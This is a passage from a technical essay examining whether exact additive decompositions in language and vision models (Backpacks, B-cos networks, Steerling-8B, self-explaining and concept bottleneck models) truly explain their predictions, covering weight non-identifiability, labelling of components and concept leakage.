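Here $x_i$ is the token's input vector and $y$ is the final vector from which the model computes its logits. Computing the matrices for an eight-token text took about 20 seconds for the 14-billion-parameter model. The relative error was below $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic, so an ordinary Qwen model has an exact sum over its input tokens, just as a B-cos language model does. Exactness therefore cannot be what makes the B-cos sum more useful.

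Golden then examined the matrices with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, and ranks the pairs by strength. For each token, nearly all the strength was in one pair or a few. A matrix's "stable rank" equals 1 when there is only one pair. Across 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest input directions in Llama 3.2 3B were close to the vectors of words such as "bridge" and "Marin". The output directions were close to the vectors of possible next words, including "most", which the model predicted.

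These results look like a discovery about the model, but the weights that fit any function would produce much the same pattern. Applied to a vector output with $n$ tokens, that recipe gives

$$J_i = \frac{y\,x_i^\top}{n\,\|x_i\|^2}.$$

These matrices also sum exactly to $y$. Each has a stable rank of exactly 1, an input direction that matches its own token and an output direction that matches the model's prediction. So neither low rank nor a match with the input and output words is good evidence that the map shows how the model works.

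The weaker pairs are more informative because the recipe has none. For "Will break", the secondary output directions in Llama 3.2 3B included "promises", "independence" and "confidentiality", all things one can break. In the late layers of Qwen 3 14B, the bridge sentence produced words such as "span", "deck" and "coast". These associations must come from the model's own layers.

Golden also steered models by applying a middle layer's matrices for "The Golden Gate" to new text. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Gemma 3 12B, asked about sights in New York, mentioned a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden takes this as validation that the map captures real semantic representations. But the paper presents the examples as pilot results, and the recipe might also steer a model, since it would add a multiple of the model's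 internal state for "The Golden Gate" to the new text. Directly comparing steering by the matrices with steering by the recipe would be a better test.

The map is accurate only for the exact input used to compute it, and Golden reports that the matrices become extremely different a short distance away. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), called the models locally linear, but the final version calls them "pointwise linear". The directions from early layers decode to unintelligible words. Most importantly, much of the computation is in the frozen multipliers, which the map takes as given.

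The choice of what to freeze also affects which calculation gets the credit. Llama's activation function multiplies two numbers that the model computes from the same input. If they are 3 and 4, the output is 12. Golden freezes the 3, so all the credit flows back through the calculation that produced the 4. Freezing the 4 instead, together with the nonlinear factor inside the 3, would produce an equally exact map that sends all the credit through the other calculation.

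In a later online comment, Golden describes the approach as capturing exactly how a model computes a representation for a particular input. That description is fair if "how" means which matrices produce the output once the multipliers have their values. But the approach gives much less information about why the multipliers had those values, or what would happen if a word changed.

### What a built-in sum rules out

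The best reply to the sceptic is that a model built to compute its output by adding components fixed in advance cannot produce every possible output. Saying that a model has a built-in sum is therefore a different claim from saying that its output can be rewritten as one. Any output can be rewritten as a sum, so no output could count against the second claim.

Additive models show this most simply. If $f(x_1, x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, then

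$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0).$$

The product $x_1 x_2$ fails this test because the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no choice of shape functions can reproduce it. The claim that a model is additive can therefore be false. Liu and Hiabu note that constraining a model to be additive can also reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point to the performance gap between additive models and random forests, which can combine inputs freely.

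The "savings bank" example allows a similar check for Backpacks. The non-negative weights for each sense number sum to 1, so sense 1, whose effects on "loan" are 4 and 5, must contribute between 4 and 5 in total, and sense 2, whose effects are −1 and −3, must contribute between −3 and −1. Unlike an ordinary Transformer, a Backpack therefore limits the logit for "loan" to between 1 and 4 in any text made up only of these two words, whatever their order and number. A reader can work out this range from the fixed effects without running the network.

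This reply answers the objection that weights can be constructed to fit any function. Constructing those weights requires knowing the output in advance, they place no limit on the output for any other input, and the model never uses them. The defence is stronger for Backpacks than for B-cos networks, though. A B-cos network does compute its matrices, but the effect of a token changes with the text, and Golden's results show that ordinary models also have sums of this form. The argument for B-cos networks therefore has to rest on the limit on each unit's output, which is what restricts them, and on the alignment that limit encourages.

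The reply does not answer the objection that a remainder can absorb every error. Steerling-8B adds up fixed concept vectors, but it also adds a residual that can be any vector, so any $h$ can be written as such a sum. Without the residual, $h$ would have to be a combination of concept vectors with activations between 0 and 1, which is a real restriction. Performance dropped when Guide Labs trained a smaller model without a residual, which suggests that the restriction matters in practice. In the released model, training discourages heavy use of the residual but does not prevent it.

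The reply also does not prevent contributions from shifting between terms. This can happen even in generalized additive models, which already compute their outputs as sums of fixed shape functions. Fixing the components in advance limits the possible totals, but it may not determine how much of a total belongs to each component.

Backpacks have this problem too. Because the weights for each sense number add up to 1, adding the same vector to sense 1 of every word and subtracting it from sense 2 of every word changes no logit in any text. This could, for example, raise every sense 1 effect on "loan" by 3 and lower every sense 2 effect by 3 without changing the weights.

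| Component | Weight | Original contribution | Contribution after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "savings", sense 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| "bank", sense 1 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| "savings", sense 2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| "bank", sense 2 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Logit for "loan" | | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The two models make identical predictions for every text, but sense 1 of "bank" contributes 4.0 in one and 6.4 in the other. Setting that sense to zero would therefore lower the logit by a different amount in each model. A shift can even reverse which of two words a sense favours, because it can raise the effect on one word and lower the effect on the other. As with additive models, a convention such as centring each sense number on zero would remove the ambiguity. Comparisons between words avoid the problem. In both models, sense 1 of "bank" favours "loan" by exactly 1 more than sense 1 of "savings"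 does, and the logit stays between 1 and 4.

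## Whether an explanation must cover how the weights are computed

A convention such as centring can determine how much of a logit belongs to each sense vector, but it doesn't explain why a vector got its weight in a particular text. In Backpacks, B-cos networks and Steerling-8B, a deep network computes the weights, and the exact sum covers only the steps after that. One could object that this leaves out the part of the prediction that most needs explaining, or reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere and this is a sensible place.

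### A negation that never appears in the sum

People who hear about Backpacks often doubt that a sum of word vectors can handle negation. Hewitt and colleagues answer that it can, as long as the text contains the necessary building blocks, because a contextualization network that recognises the negation could set the weights accordingly. This is a good answer about what Backpacks can express. But if the network works this way, it recognises the negation before the sum is computed, and the sum includes only the resulting weights, not how the network arrived at them.

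In an invented model with one sense per word, the sense of "good" has an effect of 5 on the logit for "enjoyed", while the senses of "very" and "not" have no effect on it. After "very good", the network gives "good" a weight of 0.9, so the logit is 4.5. After "not good", it gives "good" a weight of 0.1, so "good" contributes 0.5, "not" contributes 0, and the logit is 0.5. Both contributions are correct, but a reader can't learn from them that "not" is the reason the logit is so low.

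A trained Backpack might instead learn a sense of "not" that lowers the logit for "enjoyed", in which case part of the negation would appear as a contribution. Hewitt and colleagues argue about what the design allows, so their argument doesn't show which of these a trained model does.

### Different weights for the same logit

In the "savings bank" example, a different set of weights produces the same logit for "loan".

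| Component | Fixed effect | Original weight | Original contribution | Other weight | Other contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "savings", sense 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "bank", sense 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| "savings", sense 2 | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| "bank", sense 2 | −3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Logit for "loan" | | | 3.2 | | 3.2 |

With the original weights, the two senses of "bank" together supply 3.1 of the 3.2. With the other weights, "bank" supplies 1.7 and "savings" 1.5, so a reader would conclude that the words mattered about equally. In both sets, the weights for each sense number add up to 1, as required. Infinitely many other sets also meet this requirement and give the same logit. If "bank" has weight $b_1$ for sense 1 and $b_2$ for sense 2, the logit is $3 + b_1 - 2b_2$, which equals 3.2 whenever $b_1 = 0.2 + 2b_2$. Across these sets,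 the contribution from sense 1 of "bank" can be anything from 1 to 5.

A Backpack has to produce the right logits for every word with a single set of weights, which limits which weights are possible. Suppose sense 1 of "savings" and "bank" has effects of 6 and 5 on "account", and sense 2 has effects of −2 and −1. The original weights then give "account" a logit of 3.5, and the other weights give it 3.7. Someone who knew both logits could work out the weights.

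This no longer works in longer texts. The largest model that Hewitt and colleagues trained reads up to 512 tokens with 16 senses each, so its final sum can have 8,192 terms. The sum is a vector of 768 numbers that determines all 50,257 logits. Keeping every logit the same therefore imposes at most 768 conditions on the weights, and there are another 16 because each sense number's weights must add up to 1. That leaves at least 7,408 independent ways to change the weights without changing any logit. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive. Even a 50-token text leaves some freedom, since it has 800 weights and at most 784 conditions.

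*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) makes a similar argument about the attention heads inside ordinary Transformers, whose outputs are also weighted sums. If a head adds up more vectors than the number of independent directions they span (their rank), its output does not determine the weights. The paper concludes that explanations based on attention may then be unwarranted.

For Backpacks that conclusion seems too strong. Anyone with access to the model can read the weights directly instead of inferring them from the output, and only the original column in the table records what the model added. The counting argument supports a narrower conclusion: we cannot explain the weight of 0.8 by saying that the prediction required it. Many other weights would have given the same prediction, so the reason for this one must lie in the contextualization network.

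### An input that matters but contributes nothing

In B-cos networks, an input can strongly affect the output even when its contribution is exactly zero. The earlier example was a unit with input $x = (3, 4)$, weights $w = (1, 0)$ and $B = 2$. The first input contributed all of its output of 1.8, and the second contributed 0. If we remove the second input, $x$ becomes (3, 0) and points along $w$, so the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1 and the output rises from 1.8 to 3.0.

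The second input lowered the output by 1.2, although its contribution in the exact sum is zero. It turned $x$ away from $w$, which reduced the unit's dynamic weight on the first input from 1 to 0.6. The sum uses 0.6 as a fixed number, so it does not attribute the reduction to any input.

The missing effect appears in the output's rates of change. At (3, 4), the output changes at a rate of 0.984 with the first input and −0.288 with the second. Multiplying these rates by the inputs gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8 because a B-cos unit's output doubles when both its inputs double. So the same unit has two exact sums for the same input. The second input contributes nothing in one sum and subtracts 1.15 in the other, which is close to the true effect of removing it.

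The problem grows with $B$, because the exponent that encourages the weights to align with the input also makes them depend more strongly on it. Removing the second input does not change the output at $B = 1$, but raises it from 2.3 to 3.0 at $B = 1.5$ and from 1.4 to 3.0 at $B = 2.5$.

One unit does not show how a whole network behaves. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025), the source of the language-model experiments described earlier, used $B = 1.5$ for its main models, and their built-in explanations did well in tests that removed the highest-ranked tokens. Those results would have been much worse if changing weights regularly overturned the contributions. The explanations did do much worse at $B = 2.5$. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, but weights that shift when a token disappears might be a second cause.

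### Training the weights to behave like coefficients

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced self-explaining neural networks in 2018 to prevent this kind of mismatch. One network turns the input into a small number of concepts $h_i(x)$, a second computes a weight $\theta_i(x)$ for each concept, and a third part adds up the products $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$. The second network can be as complex as the designer likes, so training has to keep its weights interpretable.

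The training penalty mentioned earlier does this by pushing the weights towards the output's rates of change, which a true linear model's coefficients match exactly:

$$L_\theta = \left\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \right\rVert.$$

Here $\nabla_x f(x)$ contains the rates at which the output changes with the raw inputs, and $J_h(x)$ contains the rates at which the concepts change with those inputs. If the concepts are the raw inputs, $J_h$ drops out and the penalty is the distance between the gradient and the weights. For the B-cos unit above, the gradient is (0.984, −0.288) and the dynamic weights are (0.6, 0), so the penalty would be 0.48. Training multiplies this penalty by a factor $\lambda$ that the designer chooses and adds it to the ordinary loss.

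*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) shows what can go wrong without such a penalty. If the right answer is always $3x_1 + x_2$, a network that generates new linear weights for every input should produce 3 and 1, but it could instead set the first weight to $(3x_1 + x_2)/x_1$ and the second to 0, attributing the whole output to $x_1$. The paper proposes a gradient penalty to prevent this, but notes that the decision boundaries of very flexible networks can fluctuate rapidly at tiny scales, where a gradient may be a poor guide.

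In the original experiments, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On two smaller datasets there was a trade-off between accuracy and stability, although the penalty often improved accuracy somewhat. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability by searching near each input for the largest change in the weights relative to the change in the concepts. By this measure, their models' explanations were consistently more stable than those of popular post-hoc methods. In COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal reoffending, they compared two people whose records differed only in whether the person was African American. The model trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations for the two.

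However, an explanation can be unstable even when the weights are stable. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the network that computes the concepts. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then slightly altered a picture of a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2. The model still classified the picture as a 9, and its weights barely changed. Across the test set, an altered picture's concepts were often closer to those of a different digit than the concepts of two unaltered pictures of the same digit were to each other.

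Zheng and colleagues also attacked a model whose weights are constant. This model explains a prediction by how closely the picture resembles each of 15 learned examples. After small changes to one picture, the model still labelled it a 2, but the closest example was a 0. The penalty in self-explaining networks addresses the weights, but the explanation also includes the concepts, and nothing in the original training kept those stable.

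Wang and colleagues also object that such penalties only encourage a property during training, so they cannot guarantee better explanations. They prefer to change the architecture. But an architectural limit on how fast weights may change does not fully solve the problem either. *LiD-GLM* (2026) describes a model that adds an input-dependent part to an ordinary linear model and places a hard limit on how quickly that part can change, but the input-dependent part can still absorb or cancel the linear effects. The limit gives some protection, as does starting the training from a fitted linear model. To separate the two parts fully, one has to subtract from the input-dependent part whatever a linear function could reproduce on the training data.

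It is less clear how often this freedom causes trouble in practice. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) acknowledges that the coefficients may not be unique when each can depend on all the inputs. Yet in its test on data with known coefficients, the model recovered them reasonably well, so training does not necessarily find a misleading solution even when one exists.

The safest way to get stable weights is to make them nearly constant. *CoxSE* (2024) applied self-explaining networks to survival analysis, which predicts how long it will be until an event such as a death. As a parameter $\alpha$ increases, these models become less flexible and more stable, and in the limit they become linear. The plain linear model was the most stable model in the comparison. Giving up flexibility for stability may be acceptable for medical records with a few dozen variables, but a language model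 has to change its weights abruptly when someone inserts "not" into a sentence.

### The case for stopping at the weights

The best argument for leaving the weights unexplained is that a Backpack's weights have a precise meaning even if nobody knows how the network computed them. Skianis and colleagues argue this by comparing them with an ordinary Transformer's attention weights. Researchers have long used attention weights as explanations, assuming that a model relies most on the words it attends to most. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this, and Wiegreffe and Pinter responded with *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Skianis and colleagues, the dispute arose because the output depends nonlinearly on attention weights and different weights can lead to the same output. In a Backpack, by contrast, each weight multiplies a fixed vector and the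 result goes straight into a linear output, so "a weight is a contribution".

The first half of this comparison is right. If an attention weight in the third layer of a Transformer is 0.8, its effect on the logits depends on what later layers do with the result. If a sense in a Backpack has a weight of 0.8, its contribution can be calculated with one multiplication. The second half is less convincing because, by the counting argument, different weights can lead to the same output in a Backpack too.

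Fixed vectors also let a reader put bounds on what a component can contribute without knowing anything about the network that computes the weights. In any text that contains "bank" once, sense 1 of "bank" must contribute between 0 and 5 to the logit for "loan". Editing the sense vector leaves the weights unchanged, so the contributions remain easy to calculate. That may not be true if the text changes, because the network will compute new weights.

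This suggests that whether an explanation must cover how the weights are computed depends on the kind of change someone has in mind. For edits to a Backpack's senses, it seems reasonable to leave that computation out. A B-cos network has no fixed senses to edit, and its explanations are about the input, so leaving out how its weights change with the input is more serious.

Signed weights weaken the defence. In a differential Backpack a weight can be as low as $-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, sense 1 of "bank" can contribute anything from −2.5 to 5, so the reader can no longer tell in advance whether it will raise or lower the score of "loan". In the main model of Skianis and colleagues, negative weights made up 45% of the total absolute weight. Every sense had positive weights in some contexts and negative ones in others, and the negative share ranged from 26% to 61% across senses.

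Their own experiments also illustrate how hard it is to guess why a network chose its weights. They first looked at the word "bank", for which the model had one sense related to finance and another related to rivers. Moving from a text about rivers to one about finance raised the weight of the finance sense from 0.33 to 0.46 and lowered that of the river sense from −0.10 to −0.50. It is natural to conclude that the network uses negative weights to cancel the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word. (Even in the text about rivers, though, the river sense had a negative weight and the finance sense a positive one.)

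If that were the main purpose of negative weights, removing them should do the most damage after words with many meanings. When Skianis and colleagues removed the subtraction from the trained model, its perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350. But the loss increased by 2.45 after words with a single meaning and by only 2.24 after words with eight or more. It increased most, by at least 3.0, after punctuation, fragments of words and other tokens missing from the dictionary. They conclude that negative weights are a general-purpose part of the computation and that "bank" is only one instance. The theory had seemed plausible from the exact weights, and it took a separate experiment to find that it did not hold in general.

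### Whether fixed vectors limit the network

How much the opaque weights matter also depends on how freely the network can use the senses. Hewitt and colleagues themselves raise the worst case, in which the network treats the senses as arbitrary coordinates and could build any output from them. Cruz and Aji found some evidence that this is difficult in practice when they tried to convert SmolLM2-360M, an ordinary language model with about 360 million parameters, into a Backpack. The table gives the results of several attempts. Distillation means training the new model to reproduce the original's outputs, and factual recall is the share of simple factual blanks that the model fills correctly.

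| Version | Perplexity | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.1 | 31.55% |
| Backpack, continued training | 356.9 | 6.95% |
| Backpack, distillation | 196.3 | 4.20% |
| Backpack, distillation with the original network frozen | 236.9 | 12.45% |
| The same with 8 senses per token | 826.0 | 5.20% |

The frozen version is the most informative. The original network's hidden state already predicted the next word well, and freezing the network preserved this ability. Training only had to find senses and weights whose sum would predict the next word equally well. If a network could easily use senses as arbitrary coordinates, the perplexity should have stayed near 25.

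Cruz and Aji attribute the failure to the geometry of the original model's hidden states. In a sample of 10,000, the 32 most important directions captured only 84.9% of the variation, and capturing 95% took 287 directions. They argue that a Backpack with 32 senses cannot represent enough of this space. This explanation is incomplete, because a Backpack adds up the senses of every token in the text. Thirty different tokens with 32 senses each provide 960 vectors, as many as the model has dimensions. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that the senses could span a larger space and that their argument is not a formal proof of impossibility. The harder part may be computing suitable non-negative weights for all those vectors.

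They had no such difficulty when they kept the original hidden state and added a sum of senses to it. Perplexity was then 25.09, but by their measure the added part amounted to only 1.7%, so the model made almost all its predictions without the senses.

Skianis and colleagues looked for a Backpack inside an ordinary Transformer. An attention head computes how much weight each token gets and what to copy from it. For a token's original embedding, the copying step is a fixed linear map, so each head assigns every word in the vocabulary a fixed vector, much like a sense. A single attention layer acting on embeddings is a Backpack, and Skianis and colleagues reproduced such a layer almost exactly in this form. But when they rebuilt a whole Transformer's output from these vectors, the relative error was 0.85, so most of what the Transformer computes is outside this form.

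Both results support the claim that fixed components restrict a model, unlike the rewritten sums that can be produced for any model. They are weaker evidence about Backpacks trained from scratch. The 0.85 applies to one set of vectors, and a different set might do better. Cruz and Aji also started from a network that had learned to predict without senses, whereas ordinary Backpack training shapes the senses and the weights together. A Backpack trained that way may have learned to use some of the freedom that the converted models could not.

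### Explaining the attention itself

Researchers who study ordinary Transformers have also had to choose where an explanation stops. Circuit tracing, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, breaks a model's internal states into features, which are directions that tend to stand for something recognisable, and maps how these features affect one another and the output. To keep those effects linear, it holds the attention patterns fixed at the values they took on the given text. The resulting map can show that information about "bank" reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "bank", which is much the same gap that a Backpack's sum leaves.

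*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a growing line of work on the missing question, "why did the model attend to this token?" Much of this work starts from the score that an attention head computes before the softmax, which is the dot product of a query vector from the attending position and a key vector from the token it might attend to. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts.

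*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) first splits each vector into its average over many texts and the part specific to this one. In a one-dimensional example, suppose the query is 1 + 2 and the key is 1 + 3, with the average written first. The score is 3 × 4 = 12, and it splits into four terms:

$$12 = 1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3.$$

The second term, 3, comes from the average query and the specific key. Terms of this kind identify tokens that the head attends to more, whatever the query. The last term, 6, comes from the specific query and the specific key, and identifies pairs of tokens that match particularly well.

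With 50 active features on each side, a single score is a sum of 2,500 terms, one for each pair of features, and the result depends on how the positive and negative terms balance. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to describing attention with simple rules. However, many of the terms may be negligible. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* found that the interactions were quite sparse, and in one example text, one pair interacted much more strongly than any other.

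*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further so that fewer attention connections remain active, then traces why one position attended to another. For one attention head, the features that drove the query included some that respond to large quantities and one that responds to opposition or contrast. A reader can understand this explanation and could test it by changing the words in the input.

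*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* also observes that the features that matter for what a head copies are not necessarily the ones that determine where it attends. In the "not good" example, "good" supplied the content, while "not" determined its weight. Even an exact list of contributions may therefore omit the reasons for the weights.

The same methods should in principle work on a Backpack, because its last step also compares queries and keys. In the "savings bank" example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 mean that the score for sense 1 of "bank" was higher than the score for "savings" by ln 4, or about 1.39. Someone could divide that 1.39 among pairs of features and perhaps find that one pair accounts for most of it. But the features come from the Transformer underneath, which in the largest 2023 Backpack has 12 layers, each with attention patterns that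 would also need explaining. Explaining the weights completely would therefore mean explaining a whole Transformer. Someone who only wants to know whether "not" mattered can find out much faster by deleting the word and running the model again.

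## Whether the components mean what their labels say

In the "savings bank" example, sense 1 of "bank" contributed 4.0 to the logit for "loan". Someone inspecting that vector might find that it also raises the logits for "deposit" and "branch", and call it the finance sense of "bank". This label doesn't affect the sum, but it changes what readers expect the component to do in other texts, and those expectations may be wrong.

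### Where labels come from

People can label a component by its effect on the output or by the inputs that activate it. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes these as treating a feature as a cause of the model's outputs or a result of its inputs. A designer can also choose the label first and train the component to match it, as Guide Labs did.

If a component has a fixed vector, the easiest way to label it is by the words it promotes most. But a short list of those words leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, including the words the component makes less likely. Guide Labs gives an example in its technical report on Steerling-8B. The top words for the model's concept of academic and commercial publishing include "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin", but the concept's vector also lowers the logits for unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".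 Subtracting the concept to keep the model off the subject of publishing therefore made those unrelated words more likely. Guide Labs solved this by subtracting only the concept's positive effects.

In the original Backpack, the list can depend on an arbitrary choice. As shown earlier, adding one vector to sense 1 of every word and subtracting it from sense 2 of every word changes no prediction. Suppose sense 1 of "bank" has an effect of 5 on "loan" and 2 on "river", and the added vector has an effect of 0 on "loan" and 4 on "river". The totals are then 5 and 6, so the list for sense 1 now puts "river" above "loan", although the model's predictions are the same.

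Labelling a component by the inputs that activate it has the opposite problem, because the label may not describe what the component does to the output. A component might be active in every text about banking but promote commas. Training on labels checks only that the component is active when the label applies, so the component can also carry other information. In Steerling-8B, a good label has to fit both the activation, which determines when a concept is in use, and the vector, which determines how it affects the output.

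Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement, independent additivity, that the explanation of a sum should be roughly the sum of the explanations of its parts. Otherwise a reader has to understand combinations of concepts, and Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts form about 569 million pairs. Adding fixed vectors meets this requirement numerically but doesn't guarantee that the labels meet it. If two concepts are always active together, training can move part of one concept's vector into the other's, so that neither label describes its own vector.

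### What Backpack senses encode

The senses in a Backpack encode what Hewitt and colleagues call "predictive utility", not dictionary meanings. For "science", sense 3 promotes "fiction", "literacy" and "denial", which often follow the word. Sense 10 promotes "settled", and sense 8 promotes "experiments", "clones" and "rats". Sense 9 promotes "religion" but also the word fragments "rology" and "nec", and it's hard to think of a label that covers all three.

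The same sense number often plays a similar role for many words. Sense 3 seems to predict the next piece of a phrase, such as "cutter" after "pizza" or "rate" after "interest". Sense 14 links verbs to their objects, so for "build" it promotes "bridges" and "wall". Hewitt and colleagues say they came up with these labels themselves after looking at the lists. They suggest the consistency may come from the single network that generates all the sense vectors.

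The label of sense 14 has some independent support. Comparing words by this sense alone gave a correlation of 0.502 with human ratings of verb similarity, the highest of the paper's measures. Sense 12, labelled "relatedness", scored 0.471 on verbs but did much better than sense 14 on general relatedness (0.749 against 0.655 on one test). The labels therefore had some predictive value beyond the lists that suggested them, but only for the average behaviour of a sense number across many words.

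Some components may be impossible to label. Hewitt and colleagues note that small subwords, fragments that don't identify a single word, are hard to interpret even in English. A fragment such as "ob" can begin dozens of words, and its senses have to work for all of them. This affects much of any text. In the data from Skianis and colleagues' study of differential Backpacks, 53% of tokens were word fragments, punctuation or words missing from WordNet, a dictionary database.

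The differential Backpack's signed weights seem to make senses easier to label. For "rock", it has one sense that promotes "Rocks" and "canyon" and another that promotes "punk", "garage" and "gig". In the original design, the two most relevant senses mix geology with music. In models with 64 senses per word, the number of senses whose similarity scores correlated with human ratings above 0.6 rose from 8 in the original design to 37 in the differential one. Skianis and colleagues still do not claim that people can label every sense.

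### The river sense of "bank"

The differential Backpack's treatment of "bank", mentioned earlier, is the best example of a convincing label leading to a wrong general conclusion. Skianis and colleagues labelled two of the word's senses by their top words. The finance sense promotes "subsidiary", "mint" and "Treasury". The river sense promotes "River" and "rivers", and also "stars". They then recorded how much weight each sense of "bank" received at the word's own position in one text about rivers and one about finance.

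| Model and sense | Weight in river text | Weight in finance text |
|---|---|---|
| Differential, finance sense | +0.33 | +0.46 |
| Differential, river sense | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Original, finance sense | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Original, river sense | +0.07 | +0.06 |

In the finance text, the differential Backpack appears to cancel the unwanted river sense. If that sense has an effect of 4 on the logit for "river", a weight of −0.50 lowers the logit by exactly 2. The original Backpack leaves the weight of the river sense almost unchanged. This contrast suggested that negative weights serve mainly for disambiguation.

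The weight of −0.10 in the river text fits this account poorly, since the river sense should have a positive weight there. The weight may be negative because it serves to predict the next word, and "river" seldom follows "bank", even in a text about rivers. The label "river sense" can lead a reader to think about what "bank" means instead of which word comes next.

The results of the removal test described earlier went against the general account. When Skianis and colleagues removed the negative weights, the loss rose by 2.45 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) after words with one meaning and by 2.24 after words with eight or more. The pattern was the same in the larger models.

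The small difference between 2.45 and 2.24 means little, because it disappears when one divides the damage by the original loss. The test is also crude. Removing the negative weights nearly destroys the trained model, whereas a model trained without them is only about one perplexity point worse. Much of the damage therefore comes from senses that had adapted to the subtraction. Still, the disambiguation account predicted that the damage would rise clearly with the number of meanings, and it did not. The general explanation suggested by the "bank" example was wrong, even though every contribution in that example was exact.

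In a separate test, the task was to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When the sense weights in the two sentences were compared, signed weights were not reliably more accurate. All the measures were right 53–58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The Transformer's own hidden states did no better, so these models may be too small for the test to be conclusive. The negative weights alone were right 54.2% and 55.3% of the time in two models, slightly but measurably above chance. They therefore carry some information about meaning, and the "bank" example may show a real but minor use of them.

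### Prototypes and bird parts

Image recognition has an older version of the labelling problem. A prototype network learns a set of example images or patches, measures how similar a new image is to each, and adds up the similarity scores with fixed weights. Each component is labelled with a picture instead of a name. If a new image scores 0.9 for similarity to a stored patch of striped wing, and the patch's weight for a particular species is 5, the patch contributes 4.5 to the logit for that species.

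The picture is a less precise label than it looks, because the network compares internal vectors and a viewer has to guess whether the two wings match in stripes, colour or lighting. In the attack by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, a person who trusted the stored pictures would have concluded that a handwritten 2 looked like a 0.

Concept bottleneck models replace the stored pictures with words, which a researcher can check against the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) made this check on bird images using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. For the concept "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", no saliency method highlighted the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the maps often highlighted the bird's eye,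 whatever the concept was. In one model, the maps for brown upper parts, a striped breast and a short bill were all similar. A dagger-shaped bill was one of the few concepts whose map roughly matched its name.

The labels in the training data may be part of the problem. In the bird dataset, every picture of a species has the same concept labels, even if a branch hides the bird's leg, so a network can do well on "leg color" by recognising the species. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) therefore cautions that tests on individually labelled pictures are needed before concluding that these models cannot learn the intended features. Steerling-8B's labels have a milder form of the same weakness, since each applies to a whole chunk of text and not to the words that express the concept.

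### Concept leakage

A concept's activation can also encode information that its name doesn't describe, even when every yes-or-no prediction of the concept is correct. In an invented example, a classifier has to tell crows from blackbirds using one concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true label is 1 in every picture and can't distinguish them. During training, the network learns to give crows an activation of 0.95 and blackbirds 0.75, perhaps because of their beaks. The final layer multiplies the activation by 10 and subtracts 8.5, so crows score 1 and blackbirds score −1.

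| Bird | Activation | Contribution of "black wings" | Constant | Logit for "crow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.95 | 9.5 | −8.5 | 1.0 |
| Blackbird | 0.75 | 7.5 | −8.5 | −1.0 |

The sum is exact, and the model classifies every bird correctly. But through concept leakage, it attributes the whole difference between the species to black wings, which both have. If a user corrects the blackbird's activation to its true value of 1, the logit becomes 1.5 and the model classifies it as a crow.

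Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's version of it and $Y$ the correct answer. Task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

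so that the model's version reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. With equal numbers of crows and blackbirds, the true concept provides 0 bits about the species and the leaky activation provides 1 bit. Inter-concept leakage is the same inequality with another concept, $C_j$, in place of $Y$. A variable labelled "sports" that also reveals gender would be a case of this.

Researchers identified leakage in 2021, when they showed that a final layer can exploit concept scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that training the concepts and the final task together caused significant leakage even when researchers had removed the correlations between concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best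 accuracy achievable from the true concepts, which is 100% minus 50% in the bird example.

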